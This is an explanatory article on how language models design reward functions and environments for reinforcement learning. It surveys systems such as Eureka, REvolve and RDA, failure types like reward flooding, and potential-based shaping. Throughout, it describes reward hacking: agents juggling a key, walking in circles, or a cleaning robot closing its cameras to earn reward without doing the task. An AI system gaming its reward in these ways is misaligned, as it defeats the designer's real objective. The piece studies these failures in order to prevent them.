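# Reliability of language models as designers of rewards and environments for reinforcement learning

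## What it means for a language model to design rewards and environments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used this method to control robot hands, to play board games and video games, and more recently to train language models that write code and browse the web. For a long time people built both the environment and the rule for assigning rewards by hand. Since about 2023, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken over parts of that work. They write reward rules as program code, grade behaviour, predict the effects of actions, and write whole simulators. Whether the results are accurate enough to train good agents depends first on what "accurate"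 means, which differs according to the part the model supplies.

### A key, a door and a corridor

One example environment is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 2, a key is in cell 0, and a locked door is at cell 4. At each step the agent chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, pick up the key, drop the key, or open the door. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the door opens or after 100 steps.

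The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of the agent's cell, the key's location and whether the door is open. The transition function takes a state and an action and gives the next state, or the probabilities of possible next states where chance plays a part. For example, moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, and trying the door without the key changes nothing. The reward function gives the agent its numerical reward at each step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network, and it is what training changes.

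Suppose the reward is 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. The fastest route takes eight actions: two steps left, pick up the key, four steps right, open the door. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the return of an episode is the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the fastest route returns 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, while an agent that opens the door on its twentieth action gets about 0.14. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

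A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called sparse, and it makes learning slow. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it has to find the key, carry it to the far end and try the door by chance before it receives any reward. This happens soon enough in five cells, but much less often in the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a widely used test environment that poses the same problem on a two-dimensional grid of up to 16 by 16 squares. A successful agent there receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) and a failed one receives 0. According to the documentation, this sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical algorithms. The agent also sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, which is called an observation to distinguish it from the full state. In most environments for language agents, the agent also sees only part of the state.

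The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives credit for progress toward the goal. If the designer adds 0.5 each time the agent picks up the key, the fastest route to the door returns about 0.88. But an agent that stays in cell 0 and repeatedly picks up and drops the key until time runs out collects about 2.13, so successful training on this reward produces an agent that never opens the door.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving the true objective, which is whatever the designer wants done, whether or not anyone can compute it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its cameras. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues. A true reward and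 its proxy are "hackable" if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

That condition is easy to meet. If the reward gives the key bonus only once per episode, the best policy does open the door, since fetching the key and stopping returns only about 0.41. Yet the repaired reward is still hackable, because it ranks an agent that fetches the key promptly and stops above one that takes forty steps to get through the door. Hackability means that a wrong ranking exists somewhere among the possible policies, but whether training ends up there is an empirical question. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of this kind, says that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes and that a new objective should not be trusted even after extensive experimentation.

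### The reward design problem

In the corridor, the agent trains on one measure, the reward function R, and the designer afterwards applies another, whether the door opened. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalizes the relation between the two. It calls the second measure a fitness function, F, by analogy with evolution, and defines the optimal reward function as the one from which an agent learns to achieve the highest expected fitness over a range of environments.

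Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, adapted this definition to a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions for simulated robots. Their version has four ingredients: a world model (states, actions and transitions), a space of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward function into a policy, and the fitness function F, which gives any policy a score. Given a description of the task in words, the problem is to write the code of a reward function R so that

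F(A(R))

is as large as possible. Read from the inside out, this means: write a reward, train a policy on it, score the policy. The designer can learn about F only by submitting policies for scoring, so testing a guess in earnest costs a training run. There is also a small difference from the original definition. Singh and colleagues count fitness over the agent's whole lifetime, learning period included, while Ma and colleagues score policies that training has produced.

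Other work has adopted the formulation, including *STRIDE* (2025), on humanoid robots learning to walk and run. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), either a person supplies F or the system determines it automatically. If the system determines F, someone should check F too.

Even a human-written F is a stand-in for the true objective. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, F is the score that the benchmark's makers use to grade a policy. It is a yes-or-no test of success on 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, and a measure that varies with the task on nine others. A robot could in principle score well for distance covered with a gait that would wreck real motors. A high F is evidence about the true objective, but the quality of that evidence depends on who wrote F and how much they thought to include.

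Designers often train on R instead of F because F is sparse, as in the corridor. But writing a good substitute is hard for people too. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of the reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% described the rewards they had designed as sub-optimal.

A less obvious reason is that an agent with limited time and a limited learning algorithm may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing something else. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for each time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They trained agents on 3,240 reward functions, for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these functions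 led to higher fitness than the best one that rewarded only fitness, and all of those that did penalised thirst. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, with positive rewards once the agent had eaten.

Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and fell on either side, leaving a narrow margin for error. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still did badly, because they made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat enough. Penalizing thirst is a departure from F, and whether it helps or harms depends on its strength. The form of the reward function does not show at what strength it becomes harmful.

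Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a second experiment at greater length in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one condition no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a higher value to being hungry with a box half open than to other hungry states. The agent therefore learned to find and open boxes before they contained any food, and could already do so when food appeared.

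Singh and colleagues also point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because the fitness-based one is among the candidates. This guarantee applies only to the best reward in the space, which they approximated by near-exhaustive search in a toy world. By contrast, a single run of Ma and colleagues' search samples 80 candidates, and any particular reward that a language model writes may be much worse than F.

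### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can supply either the reward or the transitions, and it can do so by writing a program once or by giving a new answer to each query, which makes four possible roles.

In Ma and colleagues' system, the language model writes reward code. For the corridor, it would return a few lines that add up terms for the key and the door. No single reward function is correct, since many different ones lead to the same best policy. One can check whether the code runs and whether it computes what the task description calls for, but code that passes both checks can still train an agent to juggle the key. The measure that matters is therefore F(A(R)), the score of the policy trained with the generated reward. Researchers often compare this with the score from the reference reward, the human-written function that ships with the benchmark. The comparison is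 useful, but the reference reward is a competing design rather than ground truth, and Ma and colleagues' generated rewards beat it on 83% of their tasks.

A model can also act as a judge, scoring behaviour directly from a transcript or images and returning a number or a verdict. Yang and colleagues describe early forms of this that use vision-language models such as CLIP, which measure how well a picture fits a piece of text. These models supply reward by comparing what the agent sees with a description of the goal. A single episode usually has a right answer, so a judge's accuracy is its agreement with that answer. False successes (failed episodes that the judge marks as successful) and false failures (the reverse) need separate counts. The ground truth comes from a program that inspects the final state, for example to check whether a door is open, or, failing that, from a careful person.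 Designers turn to a judge mainly where no such program exists, which is also where checking takes the most work.

In the third job, the model predicts the next state. Given "cell 4, key in hand, open the door", it should predict that the door opens. A language model that takes the place of the environment at every step is a language-model simulator. The natural test is to give the same states and actions to the executable environment, the real program or system that the simulator imitates, and count how often the predictions match. If the environment involves chance, the simulator must also produce each outcome about as often as the real system does. Counting matches treats all errors alike, but some matter more than others. Getting the colour of a wall wrong is harmless, while a simulator that lets the door open without the key teaches the agent not to pick up the key.

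Finally, the model can write the environment as a program, called a code environment, which a computer then executes. A program with a faulty door rule will generally get the door wrong in the same way every time, whereas a simulator may get it wrong one time in twenty. This consistency makes the fault easier to find with a well-chosen test, but also lets an agent exploit it reliably. An accurate program returns the same next state, reward and end-of-episode signal as the executable environment, including in situations that the tests did not cover.

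Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, distinguish symbolic synthesis, where code or other explicit rules define the environment, from neural synthesis, where a neural network simulates it. They describe a shift within symbolic synthesis towards environments that systems invent from scratch. An invented environment has no original to compare with, but one can still check that its rules are consistent, that its tasks have solutions and that the reward goes to the right outcomes. Li and colleagues group quality checks under correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, and they find that only the evaluation of correctness is well established. The gap in fidelity is a particular problem because an environment can be free of bugs and still differ greatly from the setting where the agent will work.

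### Where the idea came from

Yang and colleagues' 2023 survey drew much of this together. It sorts the uses of foundation models (large models trained on broad data) by the part of the decision process they stand in for: the agent's behaviour, the transitions and rewards, the whole agent, or the environment. When the survey treats a language model as the environment, the agent is whoever writes the prompts, the prompts are the actions, and the agent receives the model's replies. In a reasoning task, the reward is 1 if the replies reach the right answer. Simulation accuracy is not relevant in this setup because the model imitates nothing. The survey covers the precursor of the language-model simulator separately, under generative models of the world, where a network learns transitions and rewards from recorded episodes and a policy then improves by practising on the network's predictions.

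Several of the open problems they list have shaped later work. Text and video from the internet mostly lack labels for actions and rewards. Environments differ so much in their states and actions that experience in one is hard to use in another. Yang and colleagues suggest text as a possible common interface. Existing methods for tying a model's output to physical reality assumed access to a simulator, which the physical world does not provide. One response to this last problem is to have a language model write the missing simulator or act as one, but the difficulty is then ensuring the quality of what the model produces.

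This raises three questions. The most direct is how often generated rewards, verdicts and transitions are right when checked against a program, a person or a real system. The second is how errors propagate into the policy. If a simulator gets 99% of single steps right and its errors are independent, it gets all eight steps of the trip to the door right about 92% of the time, and all of a 100-step episode right about 37% of the time. Even these figures may mislead, because training does not sample behaviour evenly. It moves the policy towards behaviour that earns more reward, including behaviour that does so only because of an error. The third question is what a designer can test before relying on a generated reward or environment, and how much a passed test shows when the real system is expensive, dangerous or does not exist yet.

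## How language models write and revise reward functions

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, but reading the code seldom reveals how good a policy it will produce. Most systems therefore use iterative reward design, a loop in which the model proposes a reward, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, a program or a judge scores the policy, and the model revises the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records one round of this loop on a standard task in which a simulated robot arm must press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed automatic checks that the code parsed, defined a function of the expected form, and returned finite numbers when run for one simulation step. The researchers then trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of its test episodes,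 and the worst succeeded in none.

The checks could not distinguish the best reward from the worst without training. The system kept the best reward, which had terms named "reach", "press" and "center", and gave the model a record of how each term had changed during training. The model used this record to revise the reward.

### Eureka step by step

The button-press run used the procedure of Eureka, the 2023 system from Ma and colleagues. Eureka first gives GPT-4 a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the part that computes the agent's observations, because it contains the variables that a reward can use, such as positions and speeds. The script leaves out any existing reward code. The remaining instructions, which are the same for every task, tell the model to use only variables that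 the environment provides, suggest rescaling terms with an exponential, and ask for a reward function that returns the value of each term as well as the total.

GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working reward gets one training run with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Eureka then keeps only the reward whose policy scored highest on F, the benchmark score.

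The next prompt contains that reward and a text summary of its training run, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists each term's values at regular points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum, and gives the same figures for the benchmark score and episode length. The prompt also advises GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes, and to bring a term into range if it is much larger than the others. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. The prompt includes nothing from earlier rounds except the latest winning reward and its summary.

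After five rounds, the run returns the best reward from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, testing up to 400 rewards (5 runs × 5 rounds × 16 rewards per round). Each run of 80 rewards took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

The summary is included because the benchmark score, F, does not show why a reward failed. When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the individual terms and left only F, the average normalised score on their nine general robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

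### One reward and its revision

In one of these tasks, a simulated robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. F is the number of consecutive successes. One of GPT-4's first-round rewards had a single term:

reward = exp(−20 × d)

Here d measures the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target. The reward is 1 when they match exactly (d = 0), about 0.37 at d = 0.05, and below 0.02 at d = 0.2. A policy trained on this reward scored 9.29.

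The summary showed that the reward term had settled between 0.30 and 0.34 early in training, while successes kept climbing from zero to almost nine. GPT-4 replied that the term seemed "mostly adequate" and proposed adding a penalty for large angular velocities to encourage stable spinning. Whenever the object's speed of rotation ω exceeds 5, the new function subtracts

exp(−10 × (ω − 5))

The policy trained on the revised reward scored 10.43, an apparent improvement, but the penalty does the opposite of what GPT-4 described. It is almost 1 when the speed is just over the limit of 5, then falls to 0.37 at 5.1 and below 0.01 at 5.5, so an object spinning very fast incurs practically no penalty.

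The score may have risen because the odd penalty helped, or because training runs vary by chance and Eureka trains each candidate only once. Eureka selects rewards by the policies they produce, and no step in the loop compares the code with its explanation, so Eureka can select a reward that contains a faulty term.

### The 2023 results and the search behind them

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks with a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Besides the 83% of tasks on which its rewards beat the reference rewards, they reported an average normalised improvement of 52%. The normalised score is

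(Eureka − sparse) ÷ |human − sparse|

where each word stands for the benchmark score of policies trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on F. A value of 1 is therefore equal to the human-written reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extremely high. One reward for opening a cabinet reached 11.98. The 83% is 24 tasks out of 29, and the detailed results describe these as tasks where Eureka exceeded the human reward or performed on par with it.

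This was a strong demonstration of search for its time. The benchmark's makers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work well with the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Ma and colleagues also trained five new policies on each final reward, so the reported score could not come from one lucky training run.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about any single generated reward. Each task had one human-written function, while Eureka could try up to 400 and measure each on F, the same score Ma and colleagues used to report the result. They also reported the best of the five restarts. The human designers presumably went through some trial and error too, but nobody recorded how much.

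A search over many candidate rewards can succeed even if most of them are bad. If only one reward in twenty trains a good policy, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one good reward is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, among 16 candidates, and about 98% among 80. Using the first reward without testing it would still fail 19 times out of 20. The real proportion of good rewards varies with the model and the task, but Eureka's results are consistent with this pattern. On average, the best reward from its first round did worse than the human-written one, and the search overtook the human-written reward only in later rounds.

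*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing single rewards, because it doesn't use a benchmark score to choose among candidates. The system gives GPT-4 a list of useful functions and a summary of the environment, written by an expert as Python classes. One variant adds an expert-written reward from a similar task as an example. If the code crashes, the system sends GPT-4 the error message and repeats this until the code runs, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better.

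This is better evidence that a first attempt can be good, at least on short, standard tasks for which an expert has prepared the inputs. The failures were hard to predict from the prompt. On a door-opening task, adding an example to the prompt made the result worse because GPT-4 then wrote a reward with no term for the door's movement. On a task that required stacking one cube on another, the first attempts failed both with and without an example. Xie and colleagues watched videos of the trained policies and wrote comments for the model. After two rounds of comments, success rose from zero to almost 100% when the initial reward came from a prompt with an example, but it rose less when the prompt had no example.

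### Searching with and without the benchmark score

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides methods into supervised ones, which use the benchmark score as feedback during the search, and unsupervised ones, which search without it. Among the twelve published methods it covers that learn from trained policies, it classifies nine as supervised and three as unsupervised. Eureka is supervised. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of failure types, also uses a supervised loop, which stops revising once the success rate passes a threshold. Text2Reward's version with human comments is unsupervised.

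In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call Eureka's dependence on F a chicken-and-egg problem, arguing that anyone who can write a good measure of success could arguably write a good reward just as easily. For many tasks, though, the measure of success is easier to write. In the corridor example, one line of code can test whether the door is open, but that test alone is a sparse reward. Supervised search suits such tasks well because the test already exists and running it 400 times takes only computation.

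The objection is much stronger where no one can write the test. Good driving, for example, involves smoothness, caution and consideration for other road users, which people can recognise more easily than they can define. A supervised method then has no score to rank its candidates by. Its benchmark results also do not predict how it would perform with another signal, because every selection in those experiments relied on F. Only an unsupervised method can run here, and whether it finds a good reward depends on what replaces the score.

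REvolve uses human preferences instead. People watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better policy. An Elo system, the method used to rate chess players, turns their choices into a score for each policy. The evaluators also tick boxes for what was good or needs work, and their answers go into GPT-4's next prompt. Hazra and colleagues also changed the search. Eureka keeps only the winner of each round, which can commit it too early to one kind of reward. REvolve keeps a population of rewards, divided into groups that occasionally exchange members. GPT-4 produces new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining terms from two.

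Researchers tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. New evaluators gave its best driving policy an Elo score of 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver. The best policy from Eureka, which received the same kind of human feedback in this experiment, scored 1499, and one trained on an expert-designed reward scored 1397. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between REvolve and Eureka means evaluators would prefer REvolve's driving about 61% of the time.

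Hazra and colleagues also ran both searches with a hand-written measure of success in place of human feedback. The searches with human feedback did better even on that measure, which suggests that a person's comments can guide revision better than a number can. However, each result comes from only two random seeds, because every round required ten evaluators to judge 20 pairs of videos each, and training the 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

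Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the human evaluators too. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 throughout and works as follows:

1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it, placing both hands on it and pushing.
2. It writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask.
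3. The system trains a policy on each reward and records several episodes.
4. The model looks at each recording and gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1, with a reason.
5. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score. The model then revises the list of subtasks, and after that the code.

In the package task, the robot moved the box under an early policy by leaning its chest against it. The model wrote in its comments that contact with the hands was weak. In the next version of the reward function, the robot earned reward for moving the box only while both hands were touching it.

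Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka using the same language model and training budget. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA's policies succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka's 87%. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka's, although a separate visual judge rated RDA's as closer to the instructions. RDA does not use the benchmark score, but it still needed to try many rewards. In tests on two of the tasks, its success rate was 20% with one candidate reward per round, 51% with two and 100% with eight.

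### Fourteen methods in one framework

These studies use different language models, simulators, learning algorithms and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. The October 2026 paper with the button-press run, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, addresses this with a benchmark called BIRD. It treats every method as a set of choices within one loop: how to generate rewards, which to screen out, how to train, how to score the policies, and which rewards to keep. Methods that share a choice use the same code for it. BIRD covers 14 published methods, including simplified versions of two older ones.

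The researchers compared six methods for writing reward functions on 21 simulated robot tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards. Five of the methods, including Eureka, REvolve and RDA, trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. CARD trained only four; it writes one reward per round and checks it against stored episodes before training. BIRD's version of REvolve is automated and uses no human evaluators. RDA was the only unsupervised method. The supervised methods ranked candidates by the benchmark's success test on the ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm exercises, and by total reward under the human-written reference function on most of the other tasks.

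REvolve performed best overall and fell behind RDA only on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. RDA was less consistent on the humanoid tasks and on tasks that involve physically caring for a person, where video may not show whether the robot has succeeded. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than expected given that its budget was about a tenth of theirs.

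The paper also tests whether revision helps by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidates per search, divided into rounds in different ways. A single round of 80 rewards, with no feedback, did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. With only 16 candidates, several smaller rounds beat one large round on three of the harder tasks, but dividing the candidates differently made little difference on most of the other tasks.

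This qualifies a finding by Ma and colleagues, who reported that 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16 and concluded that revision was indispensable. Newer models may write better first drafts, and several Meta-World tasks are easy enough that most methods solve them. For such tasks, generating many rewards and choosing the best with a reliable score seems to provide most of the benefit of the full loop. The researchers suggest that later rounds add little partly because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjust the weights.

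Revision also did not bring the generated rewards closer to the human-written ones. The measure used was EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences that cannot affect which policy is best. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards favour the same policies. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and the average distances rose slightly over five rounds of revision. Distance had almost no correlation with the trained policy's benchmark score. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found in 2023 that some of Eureka's successful rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones. Comparing a generated reward with an expert's is therefore not a very useful way to check it.

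### Which design choices help

The literature contains many suggestions for improving the loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 of them, some from earlier work and some new, by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. The tests covered nine tasks with five random seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

- using the version of the policy that earned the most under its own generated reward, instead of the version at the end of training;
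- giving the model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They include giving the model the environment's source code, adding tips on reward design, keeping a larger population and reporting the value of each reward term. Eureka's summaries consisted mainly of these term values, and removing them lowered its normalised score by more than a quarter in 2023. Both results may be correct, since the experiments used different models, tasks and learning algorithms. A feature that helped GPT-4 control a complicated robot hand may help a stronger model less on simpler tasks.

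With only nine tasks, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it does not prove that the 26 choices are useless. Some caution about the other four is also reasonable, because even if none of the 30 had any effect, ordinary 95% intervals would make about one look helpful by chance. One of the four, ranking by task success, requires a ground-truth measure of that success, so designers without one can use only the other three.

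### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried 24 configurations built on RDA, using four difficult Meta-World tasks, to see whether a few simple choices could outperform the published methods. The result, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA. The model describes its intended design before writing the code. The search uses the policy version that earned the most under its own reward. The judge gives a continuous score and makes two assessments, and it sees numerical data from the simulator as well as images. The current best reward stays in place until another beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the supervised signal instead of the judge's rating.

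In a pooled ranking over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, the best of the published methods, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. Every method solved one of the tasks. Of the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and older methods on seven, while the two ERA recipes tied for the highest on one.

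ERA-U is the most encouraging result here for designers with no ground truth, because it outranked most of the supervised methods even though its search never uses the benchmark score or the reference reward. But the researchers did use ground truth to develop the recipe, comparing the 24 configurations by actual task success. On that measure, which runs from 0 to 1, ERA-U led RDA by 0.21, while the configuration just before it led by only 0.01. Between the two, the researchers changed how they picked the policy version, stopped ending training runs early and increased the number of policies to the full 40, so the gain can't be attributed to any one change.

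Someone working on a task that nobody can score could run ERA-U but could not repeat the process that produced it, so they would have to assume that ERA-U works on their task too. The evidence for this assumption is ERA-U's performance on tasks outside its development set, all of which are simulated robot control tasks from public benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that the language models may have learned something about these tasks in training. They also rated videos of the policies and found that some with high benchmark scores behaved unnaturally or even harmfully, a problem that ranking by benchmark score cannot detect.

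## How generated reward functions go wrong

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats reward writing as a kind of debugging, because a designer limited to a few training runs has to find the fault in a bad reward and fix it. A search that can train a policy on every candidate reward can simply discard the bad ones.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes Door Key. Each generated function receives the environment's sparse reward, the agent's action and a few labelled facts, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It returns the sparse reward plus any bonuses or penalties it adds, which are known as shaping. An audit of the generated code found two common faults, misreadings of the environment and large numbers of small bonuses, and a rarer one, bonuses too small to matter.

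### Misread actions and invented fields

A MiniGrid agent faces in one direction at a time. Action 0 turns it left, action 1 turns it right, and action 2 moves it forward. Some generated rewards got these numbers wrong, for instance by treating them as directions of travel. A constructed example of the mistake is

`if action == 1 and goal_x > agent_x: reward += 0.02`

The line of code is meant to reward a step to the right when the goal lies to the right. In MiniGrid it rewards turning on the spot, so an agent that spins in place collects the bonus at every step.

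Other functions relied on information that the environment does not supply. Generated code often reads a field with a call such as `info.get("door_open", False)`, which returns the second value, `False`, if the field does not exist. The reward function then runs without an error but treats the door as closed throughout training, so the agent never receives the bonus for opening it.

Both examples would pass the automatic checks from the button-press experiment, because their code parses and returns finite numbers. Someone who knows the environment could spot either fault by reading one line.

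### When small bonuses outweigh the goal

Reward flooding occurs when small bonuses, repeated at every step, outweigh the reward for finishing the task. On the 8-by-8 version of Door Key, one generated function added 0.02 for each forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, so it accumulated a high reward but reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

A constructed example shows why such a small number is enough. Suppose that the agent receives a bonus b at every step, that reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, and that there is no time limit. With discount factor γ, an agent that never finishes collects

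b + γb + γ²b + … = b ÷ (1 − γ)

An agent standing next to the goal can take the 1 or keep walking and collect b ÷ (1 − γ). Never finishing is worth more whenever

b > 1 − γ

The distance to the goal makes no difference, since an agent further away collects the same bonuses on its way and then has the same choice. The study used γ = 0.99, which makes the threshold 0.01. A bonus of 0.02 per step is then worth 2 in total, twice as much as the goal.

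A time limit helps less than one might expect, because 69 steps of this bonus are worth slightly more than 1. The real function gave a little less reward than the constructed one, because it rewarded only forward steps and an agent going in circles also has to turn. The tightest loop, around four squares, has as many turns as steps and averages 0.01 per action. A loop around the edge of a 3-by-3 block has eight steps and four turns and averages 0.013. Door Key's goal reward is also less than 1, because it shrinks with the number of steps taken, and this lowers the threshold further.

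A bonus at or below the threshold can still hinder learning. Another first draft for the same task gave a reward of 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key while the door was closed. Holding the key for N steps is worth 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which passes 0.25 after 29 steps. An agent that can reliably reach the goal still does better by opening the door, since the goal reward follows soon afterwards. But early in training the agent has rarely reached the goal, so in its experience opening the door ends the per-step reward in exchange for a single reward of 0.25. In a trial run of 500 episodes, the policy succeeded 29% of the time.

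A policy trained on this reward after three rounds of revision succeeded 99% of the time. The revised function no longer rewarded the agent for holding the key, gave 0.3 for opening the door, and penalized the agent after 60 steps without a change of position. The researchers also say it tracks the agent's progress through each room to guide exploration. But the printed code only records the furthest column the agent has reached and never adds anything to the reward for it, so those lines have no effect on training. As with Eureka's penalty on spinning, the description of the revision does not accurately reflect the code.

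The remaining fault, weak shaping, is the opposite of flooding. A bonus of 0.001 for picking up the key, for example, would be hard to distinguish from training noise. Weak shaping was rare in the audit, and the researchers could not label it as reliably. Their program reports flooding when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, and weak shaping when the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. A bonus that is never given because of a misnamed field could produce the same low figures as one that is too small, but increasing it would have no effect.

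### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that cannot make endless loops worthwhile. The designer gives every state a number Φ, the potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The added reward at each step is

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and gives the credit back when it leaves. This is potential-based shaping.

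In the corridor example, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Picking up the key now earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Dropping it on the next step loses 0.5, or 0.45 after one step of discounting, so an agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key gains nothing. An agent that carries the key to the door loses 0.05 on each of its four steps and another 0.5 when the door opens, because Φ is 0 once the episode is over. After discounting, these losses cancel the reward for picking up the key, so the fastest route still returns 0.48, as it did without shaping. The shaping can still speed up learning, because the agent receives a signal as soon as it picks up the key.

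The same cancellation happens along any path. Each potential appears twice in the discounted total, once with a plus sign as the agent arrives in a state and once with a minus sign as it leaves. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If Φ is 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(first state) is left. No action can change that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derives the result by showing that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(state). The slides also give an early example of the problem, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

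*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but showing that requires knowing more about how the task's environment works.

Most generated rewards do not have the potential-based form. A single reward of 0.2 for picking up a key, for example, is never offset by a later deduction. Eureka's exp(−20 × d), for the robot hand, rewards the agent at every step for being near the target orientation, whether or not it is getting nearer. Converting such functions afterwards is not simple. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one, but, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, Behboudian and colleagues later showed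 that the conversion can alter the best policy. They suggested gradually reducing the shaping to zero during training.

### Letting the model supply only the potential

If a language model provides Φ and ordinary code computes the difference, the model's mistakes should cancel too. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose a system built on this idea. A language model divides the task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. Φ is the rating multiplied by a constant. They argue that the ratings can be wrong in any state, by any amount, without changing the best policy. They computed the best policy in a three-state environment under four potentials, one of which was up to 20 times as large as the ordinary reward, and got the same policy each time.

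The guarantee concerns the best policy, which a training run of limited length may not find. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad Φ can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering the agent away from useful parts of the environment. Their experiment could not measure this slowdown because they trained agents on a 6-by-6 Door Key with the shaping switched off. They did so because rating every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors would have taken weeks.

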